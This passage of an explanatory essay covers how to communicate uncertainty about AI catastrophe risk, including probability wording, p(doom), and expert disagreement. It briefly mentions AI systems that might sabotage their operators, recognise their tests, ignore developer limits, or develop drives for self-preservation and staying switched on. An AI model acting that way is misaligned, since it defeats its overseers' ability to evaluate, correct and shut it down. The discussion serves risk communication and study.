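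If the result for evidence quality also applies here, admitting that alignment cannot yet be guaranteed should make people trust a developer's safety results somewhat less, by perhaps a quarter of a standard deviation, and rely on them somewhat less when making decisions. Both changes would be justified. Experiments on other subjects suggest that trust in the speaker would fall slightly or not at all.

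Warnings about alignment differ from the messages in the main experiments described above, where participants received a figure or a finding and the uncertainty qualified it. With alignment, the uncertainty is often the whole message, so trusting "the claim" can mean believing that the system is safe or believing that nobody can yet show that it is. An honest speaker wants people to believe the statement about the limits of the evidence, and to lower their confidence in the system's safety to the level that the evidence supports. A low score for trust in the information could therefore come from someone who fully understood the warning, or from someone who decided that the experts don't know what they are talking about.

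The finding about the speaker's reputation is the least secure part of the comparison. The speakers in these experiments were mostly statisticians, officials and scientists, usually describing something they had not made and did not sell. When a company says it can't guarantee that its own product is aligned, people may reasonably ask why it is releasing the product. That question does not arise when a statistician gives a range for unemployment. The results therefore apply more directly to an independent evaluator or a public agency making the same statement than to a company.

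## Words, numbers and ranges for stating a risk

A speaker who decides to be open about a risk still has to choose how to state it. Most people use words such as "unlikely", but speakers and readers often attach very different odds to the same word. American intelligence officials discovered this by accident in 1951.

### What "serious possibility" meant

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of the chance that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. They concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the estimate, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised, because he and his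 staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

Kent then asked his fellow board members the same question. All of them had agreed to the wording, but one had meant odds of 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the others something in between. This disturbed him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. Because of the phrase, a group of experts had approved a sentence without noticing that they disagreed about its meaning.

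Kent and a colleague drew up a table that assigned odds to five expressions, from "almost certain" (about 93%) down to "almost certainly not" (about 7%). They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted analysts to use it without adjectives such as "serious" or "distinct". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that the table gave language a bogus precision and that many readers would still miss the intended meaning. Kent gave up trying to get the agencies to adopt a fixed vocabulary.

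Warnings about AI use language similar to that of the 1951 estimate. When Paul Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI, one reader could have taken him to mean 2% and another 40%. A speaker who has no odds to give could follow Kent's rule and say more plainly that loss of control is possible and that nobody can say how likely it is.

### How readers take official terms

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, adopted a fixed vocabulary. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and "unlikely" means a probability below 33%. The US intelligence agencies eventually adopted one too, in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that analysts call ICD 203. The two vocabularies share several words but define them differently.

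Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understood the IPCC's probability terms. They showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences adapted from an IPCC report and asked what probability the scientists had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also open the IPCC's table defining the terms, and others saw a range of percentages beside each term.

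| Term | IPCC definition | ICD 203 definition | Median reading with no range in the sentence | Median reading with a range beside the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no range, 53% of readings fell outside the IPCC's definitions, and a quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Putting a range beside the term cut the share of wrong readings to 41%. When the researchers narrowed that range, the volunteers' own estimates of what the term could cover also narrowed, so they had noticed how wide the range was.

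The volunteers did worst at the low end of the scale, which is the end that matters for rare disasters. The typical reader took "very unlikely" to mean a one-in-three chance. The wording of the test sentences may explain some of this error. Several contained double negatives, such as a claim that it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would "not continue to become more frequent", and a reader who lost track of the negatives could easily have given too high a number.

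However, the general pattern does not depend on those sentences. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) summarised a later study with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Adding a range beside the term again helped, but it raised the share of readings that matched the official definitions only from 27% to 40%.

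The IPCC's definitions may be part of the problem. "Likely" covers 66% to 100%, so it includes "very likely", which is not how people normally use the terms. Budescu advised the panel to redraw the bands so that they matched ordinary usage and did not overlap, and to print a range whenever it used one of the terms.

The ICD 203 bands do not overlap, and *Verbal probabilities*, by Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, found that readers understood the terms better when the text included the bands. The study showed 924 people sentences from intelligence reports and measured how far each person's range for a term overlapped with the official one. The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only the words and 66% for those who saw the numbers in brackets. It was 39% for people who could click through to a table of definitions, which fewer than half of them did. A developer who defines "unlikely"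 in an appendix to a safety report should therefore expect most readers to use their own definition.

Two phrases that convey the same odds can also leave people with different impressions. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* reports eight experiments by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues. In one, 481 people in the UK read about climate outcomes that were either "unlikely" or had "a small possibility". Both groups put the chance at roughly 20%, but 48% of those who read "unlikely" thought that a scientist using the term was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility". Negative terms like "unlikely" make people think of reasons why the event won't happen, while positive terms like "a small possibility" make them think of reasons why it might. In a later experiment, a numerical range of 10–33% worked much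 like "a small probability". The wording didn't affect how concerned people felt in that experiment, but in another, people were more concerned about climate change when a temperature projection used a positive term instead of a negative one. A developer who calls loss of control "unlikely" may therefore encourage people to dismiss it more than the odds alone would.

The IPCC and ICD 203 vocabularies don't distinguish between very small risks. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, and the lowest band in ICD 203 runs from 1% to 5%. Only numbers can express the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in a million, which for a catastrophe could decide whether a government acts at all.

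Speakers nevertheless prefer words, while audiences tend to prefer numbers, especially when a decision is important. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, Dhami and Mandel's review of this research, notes that words make it easier for speakers to keep their credibility after a wrong prediction. Nobody can show that an estimate of "serious possibility" was too high or too low.

### Likelihood and confidence

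People can't tell from a probability how good the evidence behind it is, so the IPCC has a second scale. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes *likelihood*, the probability of an outcome, from *confidence*, a judgement about whether a finding is valid. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high", depending on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how far the evidence and the experts agree. The guidance warns against treating confidence as a probability.

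The guidance also limits likelihood statements to events for which authors have high or very high confidence in the likelihood. If the underlying processes are poorly known or nobody can measure them, authors should not state a level of confidence either. Instead they should describe the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, and explain what the outcome depends on. They should never use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know".

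Under the IPCC's rules, a developer with good data from real use could give a likelihood for everyday misconduct by its system. The chance that a much more capable system would turn against its operators seems to belong in the "poorly known" category, where the rules would permit a phrase such as "limited evidence, low agreement" but no number. The developer would still have reason to describe that risk in words, because the same guidance encourages authors to report on improbable outcomes with severe consequences even when they have no figures.

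ICD 203 similarly distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement, and forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only the word "high". The National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, reports that assessments combining the two confused senior readers. A developer following the rule might write: "We think this model is unlikely to sabotage its operators. Our confidence in that judgement is low, because the model may recognise our tests."

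Even with two separate sentences, the distinction takes some effort to grasp. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* notes criticism that IPCC authors applied the scales inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remained unclear. The public, who have had no guidance, are unlikely to find the distinction easier.

### The argument over p(doom)

In public discussion of AI, people often skip both scales and give a single number. A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Experts' figures vary enormously, and people also disagree about whether anyone should state the risk in this form.

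In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith broke the route to catastrophe into premises and assigned a probability to each. He preferred numbers to a phrase like "significant risk" because they communicated his best guess and made disagreement more productive. A critic can reject one premise and see how much the total changes. Writing down their odds would also have shown the members of Kent's board that they disagreed before the State Department found out. Numbers also let readers see when Carlsmith changed his mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate for a catastrophe by 2070 was now above 10%.

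Carlsmith also pointed out weaknesses in his own method. People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer list of premises tends to produce a lower overall probability. A catastrophe could also happen even if some of his premises were false, so he described estimates built from them as lower bounds.

The argument against stating the risk as a number is that the number has no solid basis. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* examines how forecasters might justify one. Insurers can use past cases and physicists can use a theory, but there are no past cases of an AI wiping out the species that built it, and no theory predicts how a society will develop and control advanced AI. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which the essay calls "feelings dressed up as numbers". Because people usually associate figures with measurement,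 a guess of 10% can seem better founded than the same guess in words.

A good track record on other questions does not help much either. In the essay's example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another is just as good but never goes below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of outscoring the second. Someone who has predicted elections well might therefore say 1% about AI when the right answer is one in a million, and nobody could tell from their record.

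Different people also use the label for different events. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" can mean human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for calculating its probability. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction and a 20% chance that humans permanently lose control of their future could honestly give either figure as their p(doom). A risk by 2070 is also not comparable with a risk by 2100 or with one that has no date.

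Non-experts may also misunderstand what kind of number a stated probability is. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of an investment strategist who told CNBC that the odds of AI destroying humanity by mid-century were 50/50. The strategist was stating a degree of belief, but an ordinary viewer would take it as an estimate of how likely the event is, like a weather forecast.

These objections make a convincing case against treating p(doom) as a measurement, but a weaker one against stating it as an opinion, because people who refuse to give a number are still judging the risk. A government that leaves AI companies alone is also acting on a view of the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point by comparing AI to the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers had no large statistical trials when they warned against the launch. People who cannot avoid a choice have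 to work with rough and contested probabilities. The essay against p(doom) accepts forecasts of this kind as academic work and says they may help companies with their own decisions, but it objects to governments imposing burdens on people because of numbers that nobody can justify to them.

### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes replacing the single probability with two numbers to show how much is unknown. Both come from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. *Plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

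Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. You know that at least one of the six sides has a star, so your belief in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so the plausibility is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star, but that answer would hide that you have not seen half of the die.

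The same method works for a catastrophe. An analyst divides a total weight of 1 between evidence for the catastrophe, evidence against it, and an uncommitted part that represents ignorance. Suppose the weights are 0.3 for, 0.2 against and 0.5 uncommitted:

- Belief = 0.3
- Plausibility = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- Gap between them = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, the uncommitted weight

Dividing the evidence for the claim by all the evidence that points either way, as Lohn's examples do, gives a single probability of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. Very different states of knowledge can produce the same 0.6.

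| Evidence for | Evidence against | Uncommitted | Belief | Plausibility | Single probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.6 |

A listener who heard only "60%" could not tell whether the speaker had evidence that establishes the odds, like the person in the first row, or knew almost nothing, like the person in the last row.

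An analyst can ask experts for the weights directly or calculate them from a stated probability, and Lohn shows how much the calculation depends on the analyst. Suppose an expert is 20% certain of a catastrophe and 80% certain that there won't be one. An analyst who considers this expert only 30% reliable would multiply both weights by 0.3, which gives 0.06 for, 0.24 against and 0.7 uncommitted. This discount lowers belief from 0.2 to 0.06 and raises plausibility from 0.2 to 0.76. The method shows how much is unknown, but it can still be criticized for false precision because the reliability score is itself a guess.

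No published study appears to have tested whether lay readers understand belief and plausibility. Lohn expects the terms to catch on easily because people already use both words. Research on verbal probability suggests that this familiarity may instead cause misunderstanding, because readers interpret familiar words in their own ways. In everyday speech, a catastrophe with a "plausibility of 0.8" sounds like one that will probably happen, but the figure means only that there is little evidence against it.

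Readers might also take "0.3 to 0.8" as a range for the probability and settle on the middle. Lohn cautions that interpreting the numbers as a range for the probability is not always correct, particularly when the evidence comes from experts who contradict each other. Glenn Shafer, who developed much of the theory, also resisted this interpretation, according to *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (2013).

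The idea may work better without the technical terms. Lohn recommends that policymakers ask how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur, and then how strong it is that the risk won't. A speaker could answer both questions in ordinary language: "There is some evidence that this could happen and a little less that it won't, but about half of what we would need to know is missing." It is also untested whether people would understand this better than a single percentage, though testing it would be easy.

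### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In early 2025, space agencies had to explain a changing probability of disaster to the public. Astronomers had discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 at the end of December 2024. It was large enough to devastate a city and had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's estimate of that chance passed 1% in late January and reached 3.1% on 18 February. Less than a week later, it had fallen to 0.004%.

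The agencies had prepared the public for these changes in the estimate. When the European Space Agency first publicised the risk in January, it explained that an asteroid's impact probability often rises at first and then drops quickly to zero as more observations come in. NASA pointed out that earlier asteroids had risen on its risk list and later dropped off it. People who had heard this had a reason not to take the tripling of the figure as a sign of growing danger, or its collapse as proof that the astronomers had made a mistake.

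A simplified example shows why the probability behaves like this. Early observations give only a rough orbit, so the asteroid's possible positions on the day of the possible impact form a long line, with Earth somewhere on it. Earth is about 12,750 km wide. If the line is 1,275,000 km long and every position on it is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1%. Better observations might shorten the line to a third of its length, 425,000 km. If Earth is still on the line, it takes up three times as large a share, so the chance rises to 3%. Otherwise, the chance falls to zero.

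There is a one-in-three chance that Earth will still be on the shorter line, so the average of the possible new estimates is 1/3 × 3% + 2/3 × 0%, or 1%, the same as before. The astronomers could not know which way the next estimate would go, but they knew in advance to expect either a rise to 3% or a fall to 0%.

The uncertainty about the asteroid's path came almost entirely from ignorance rather than randomness, because the orbit was already settled and astronomers lacked precise measurements of it. This complicates Lohn's argument that probability suits randomness better than ignorance. Probability worked very well here because astronomers knew how large their measurement errors were and had a reliable theory of how objects move. The essay against p(doom) likewise treats asteroids as an exception among threats to humanity, since scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can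 extrapolate from them to large ones.

Neither advantage exists for AI. If an expert's p(doom) rises from 10% to 20%, the cause could be new evidence, a change of mood or a different definition of doom. No scheduled observations will settle the question within weeks, and a developer cannot truthfully tell the public that the figure will probably rise and then fall to zero. But a developer could name in advance the test results or incidents that would make it raise or lower its estimate, just as ICD 203 calls for intelligence analysts to identify indicators that would alter their judgements.

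## How audiences take disagreement among experts

An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe between 5% and 50% is unsure. If one expert is sure the chance is 5% and another is sure it is 50%, a listener hears the same two numbers but has a different problem, because the experts cannot both be right. In *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* (2015), the psychologist Michael Smithson calls the first situation ambiguity, which can come from a single message, and the second conflict, which requires at least two messages.

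The debate about AI contains both disagreement between experts and individual experts' own uncertainty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists personal estimates of p(doom) that run from below 0.01%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) separated disagreement from uncertainty in experts' forecasts about AI and found that each accounted for roughly half of the total variation.

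### Vague experts and clashing experts

Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, compared how people reacted to two equally believable sources when their messages were vague but agreed and when their messages contradicted each other. Both cases gave the same amount of information overall. Across three studies, people generally preferred the vague sources that agreed and considered the conflicting ones less credible.

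The preference for agreement was strong when the outcome was good, but people split almost evenly when the outcome was bad, and they preferred conflict when a bad outcome was very likely. Perhaps a dispute lets people hope that the gloomier expert is wrong. However, the conflicting sources lost credibility whether the outcome was good or bad. If this applies to AI, people may not mind hearing that experts disagree about a catastrophe, but they may still think less of the experts.

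Smithson suggests two reasons why people prefer vague experts to experts who disagree. People may suspect that experts who contradict each other are untrustworthy. They also have to disagree with at least one of them, whereas they can agree with two vague experts and tolerate the uncertainty.

*Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, a later experiment with gambles for money, found a limit to the effect. When people chose between a low, certain payment and a high, uncertain one, it made no difference whether the uncertainty came from vagueness or from conflict. They overwhelmingly avoided conflict only when choosing between a conflicting gamble and an otherwise identical vague one. People rarely face that choice with AI, so they may mind the conflict less than Smithson's first studies suggest. But the experiment examined choices and does not show whether the sources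 kept their credibility.

### Why people think experts disagree

People who hear experts disagree also form a view of why. In *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015) asked 342 Americans to rate seven forecasts each, from a set of 56 on subjects such as terrorism, health and the economy. Participants rated how much experts disagreed about each forecast, and rated possible causes such as incompetence, bias and the complexity of the subject.

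Different groups connected disagreement among experts with different causes. People who knew little about a subject, or scored lower on reasoning tests, saw more disagreement where they thought the experts were less competent. Those who said they knew more about the subject saw more disagreement where they suspected that money or ideology had biased the experts. People who scored higher on the tests associated disagreement with complexity and chance, but also with bias.

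Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), in *Why do scientists disagree?*, had 605 Americans read about a real dispute over sea level rise, marijuana or dark matter. Participants then rated 30 possible causes of such disputes from 1 ("never a cause") to 5 ("almost always"). The causes fell into three groups: the scientists' methods and competence, their interests and values, and the difficulty of the subject. Every group averaged between 3.1 and 3.5 for every dispute, so people found all three explanations about equally believable.

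Respondents did not treat methods and competence as separate causes of disagreement, so the two ended up in one group. To a scientist, using a different method is a normal reason to reach a different answer and does not imply incompetence. But a lay listener who learns that AI experts disagree because they use different methods may conclude that some of them don't know what they are doing.

In a second study of 373 people, those who trusted science less were more likely to blame disagreement among experts on interests and values. Dieckmann and Johnson also describe German research in which people were more suspicious of the motives of two disagreeing scientists when one worked in industry and the other at a university, as in many disputes about AI.

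### One expert from each side

People who can't judge the arguments often side with the larger group of experts. According to an abstract reprinted on the blog Dispatches from Turtle Island (2023), Johnson, Mayorga and Dieckmann found that majority vote was among the strongest influences on which group of scientists people thought was right, along with replication, the quality of the information and the scientists' experience. But news stories often quote one expert from each side, which makes it hard to tell which view most experts hold.

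Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether exact numbers would prevent this distortion. He gave people a table showing how many critics liked, disliked or had mixed feelings about each of ten unnamed films, and asked them to estimate each film's overall score on a review website. The critics agreed that five films were good and were divided over the other five. Some participants also read a line from the most positive review and a line from the most negative one, labelled to show how extreme they were.

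In all three versions of the experiment, people who read the two quotations distinguished less sharply between the good films and the mediocre ones, even though everyone had the full count, which should have made the quotations irrelevant. The effect was fairly small in the first two versions (*d* = 0.29 and 0.35) and larger in the third (*d* = 0.59), where people had to rate each quotation, which ensured that they read it. Koehler suspects that the effect is stronger in ordinary news, where a vivid quotation attracts more attention than a statistic.

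The third version also measured how much agreement people saw among the critics. The average score was 3.63 with the table alone, 2.53 with the two extreme quotations, and 4.48 with quotations from two typical reviews. A journalist's choice of quotations can therefore make experts seem more or less united than they are.

A second experiment used economists' real answers to policy questions, including one about a carbon tax, on which most of them agreed. Readers who saw a comment from each side were less likely to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that the share who saw a consensus fell by about one-third.

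A television debate between Yampolskiy and LeCun would suggest that AI researchers fall into two camps at opposite extremes. Two typical researchers would be more representative, but viewers might not realise that some other researchers expect a disaster. To choose speakers fairly, an editor needs to know how opinion is distributed among researchers.

### What surveys of AI experts found

The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

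An invented group of ten researchers shows how both figures can be correct. Suppose their answers are 0%, 1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 12%, 15%, 30% and 90%. The median is the midpoint of the ordered list, here 5%. The mean is the total, 162, divided by ten, or 16.2%. Now remove the researcher who said 90%:

| | All ten answers | Without the 90% answer |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 8% |
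| Researchers above 10% | 4 of 10 | 3 of 9 |

One person has doubled the mean without moving the median. A reader who sees "AI researchers put the risk at 16%" will probably imagine a typical researcher saying 16%, but eight of these ten gave a lower figure. "Researchers put the risk at 5%" describes the middle of the group better, but it hides the two who said 30% or more, and it would be equally true if all ten had said 5%. The mean is still useful for some decisions. A minister who didn't know which of the ten to believe, and weighted them equally, would estimate the risk at 16.2%.

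Neither figure shows how much the researchers disagree, so a speaker should add a measure of spread. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* shows how to do this for a forecast about when AI could automate all jobs. The median expert gave this a 20% chance of being possible by 2048, while the middle half of experts gave answers from 1% to 60%. For the 2023 question on extinction, a speaker could add that a large minority gave a probability above 10%.

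The 2023 figures are now history. The newest survey, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked experts for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. They answered once for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and once for a world where it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. The median answers were:

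| Progress in AI by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These numbers can't show whether experts have become more worried since 2023, because the question is different. It includes disasters that most people would survive and leaves out a permanent loss of human control in which few people die.

Individual warnings can sound far more alarming than the survey. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several recent ones. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, said the chance of extinction within the next decade was above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Part of the apparent conflict comes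 from the wording, since the estimates have different time limits and conditions.

Much of the disagreement among experts is real. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked together on the same question, with an agreed definition and date. The concerned group, all specialists in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with strong records on other questions, put it at 0.12%.

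### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts, about two-thirds of them academics, to find the beliefs behind such differences. Their opinions fell into two clusters. Experts in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. Those in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

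Many of the experts knew little about safety research. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. The share was 63% for "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew that idea well or fairly well. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% believed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

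Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. This may be true, but the correlations were weak, and people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. Knowing about instrumental convergence, for example, explained only about 5% of the variation in whether experts thought the risks overstated (*r* = −0.23). Field also randomly assigned participants to read either a short warning about advanced technology or a short, ordinary news article about AI. The warnings had no clear effect on their beliefs, although people learn much less from a few minutes' reading than from studying a subject.

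The sample is also a problem, because only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. The answers also predate the AI advances of 2026. At the time, 42% of the experts agreed that AI scientists that outperform humans were too far away to worry about, and fewer might agree now.

### Stating what experts agree on

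Communicators have often responded to false balance on climate change by stating the consensus. Koehler cites a figure that about 97% of climate research and experts support the view that humans are warming the planet. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research in which people gave less weight to climate change deniers after a statement emphasising the consensus. Koehler is more cautious in *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think*. He calls saying where most expert opinion lies an "imperfect remedy", because his participants had exact counts and still misjudged them.

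Critics also argue that people don't judge such statements neutrally. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* presents evidence that people's values shape what they believe most scientists think, on subjects including climate change, nuclear waste and concealed handguns. People who dislike what a consensus implies may doubt that it exists. This is compatible with the Northwestern result, because a message can shift opinion somewhat without overcoming people's values.

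The larger difficulty for AI is that experts don't agree on the size of the risk the way 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The nearest equivalent is a one-sentence statement from 2023, signed by hundreds of researchers and industry leaders, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But a list of signatures can't show how many others would have refused to sign.

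### Explaining the disagreement

A speaker can also explain why the experts disagree. In the 2026 survey, the median estimate for 2100 was five times higher if AI progressed rapidly, so two experts with similar views of the danger could give very different overall estimates if they expected different rates of progress. The forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. Non-experts can follow these reasons, which concern the future rather than anyone's competence or motives.

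It is uncertain whether explaining what experts disagree about would protect their credibility. Schneider and colleagues found that mentioning expert disagreement lowered trust in a COVID-19 figure, but they did not tell people what the experts disagreed about.

The closest evidence from AI comes from a talk at Harvard in March 2026, where Nate Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction and the moderator, Kestin, put counterarguments to him. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 members of the audience before and after. Their median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and on average they became more confident in their answers. Among those who knew only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did. Hearing objections evidently didn't leave this audience too confused to form a view. But they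 had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, there was no comparison group, and the speaker and moderator ran the study themselves.

### What counts as a consensus on alignment

The experts in Field's survey agreed more about what to do than about how large the risk is. Among respondents, 77% thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often wastes time and slows progress. Yet 43% thought that people generally overstated the catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth held that view but still wanted researchers to be concerned. It would be fair to say that most AI experts surveyed think researchers should take catastrophic risk seriously, but false to say that experts agree AI will probably destroy us.

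Forecasters also disagree less about smaller disasters. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Members of the public gave 35%. They would learn more about this risk from hearing that both groups of forecasters think such an event is likely than from another argument about extinction.

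Field did not ask his survey respondents whether anyone can currently guarantee that an advanced AI system is aligned, so his survey can't show what percentage of them think nobody can. Pachocki and Selsam both accept that nobody can, despite their differences, and a sceptic who considers catastrophe very unlikely can accept it too. A single developer with a sound guarantee would disprove the claim, but none has produced one. A speaker can therefore present the lack of a guarantee as common ground, and the probability of catastrophe as something experts dispute.

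## Why admitted uncertainty is taken as a reason to dismiss the risk

A person can accept that nobody can guarantee alignment and still conclude that there is nothing to worry about. Some people dismiss warnings because they suspect marketing, but others reason their way there in three steps:

1. Nobody can show that AI will cause a catastrophe.
2. What nobody can show should count as improbable.
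3. Improbable risks need no action.

People who dismiss the risk as uncertain are right that nobody can show AI will cause a catastrophe. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, records the investor Marc Andreessen's complaint that the case for existential risk lacks testable hypotheses. Researchers can test some steps towards a catastrophe, such as whether a model ignores the limits its developers set, but nobody can test the catastrophe itself without causing it. Nobody can show that AI won't cause one either, so a listener who hears only that the risk is unproven may relax for no good reason.

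### From "unproved" to "improbable"

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" to the argument that because a situation is too uncertain for anyone to predict, it will be fine. He asks readers to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, and hardly anyone would find that comforting.

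He then looked for a better argument behind the fallacy. One candidate was to count scenarios. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or long dead, so if killing everyone is one possibility among a hundred, its chance seems to be 1%. But this only works if all hundred are equally likely, and anyone could halve the figure by thinking up another hundred harmless scenarios.

People may also dismiss the risk because they treat anything unproved as having a probability of zero. Alexander recalls doctors saying early in the COVID-19 pandemic that there was "no evidence" of the virus spreading between humans. Nobody had yet studied the question, so there was also no evidence that it couldn't spread that way.

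Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is to give any statement a probability of 50%, which has much the same weakness as counting scenarios. Someone who knew nothing about AI would have to give 50% to human extinction, 50% to people keeping control of powerful AI, and 50% to powerful AI never arriving. Only one of these can happen, yet the probabilities add up to 150%. Ignorance alone doesn't support a middling probability any more than a low one. Alexander's 33% estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction came from thinking about the subject at length, not from this rule.

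### What Cowen argued

Alexander was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, whose position is more careful than the fallacy. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) points out that nobody at the start of the printing press or fossil fuel era foresaw what it would bring. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, "where all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". In a passage Alexander does not quote, Cowen also supports work on alignment and mentions having funded some of it.

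Cowen himself raises the objection that you wouldn't board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land safely. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option, because the long period of stability that most living Americans have known is ending anyway, so the choice is whether to get something in return. AI could bring immense benefits and help with other threats to humanity's survival, and he expects that waiting would let China take the lead, since he sees no prospect of international cooperation.

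In Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), Cowen called Alexander's account "a gross misrepresentation". He complained that Alexander had ignored his point that AI development is "happening anyway", the argument about China, and Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can put odds on the outcomes. He also suggested that people can't do much more to make AI safe until they have seen more of it.

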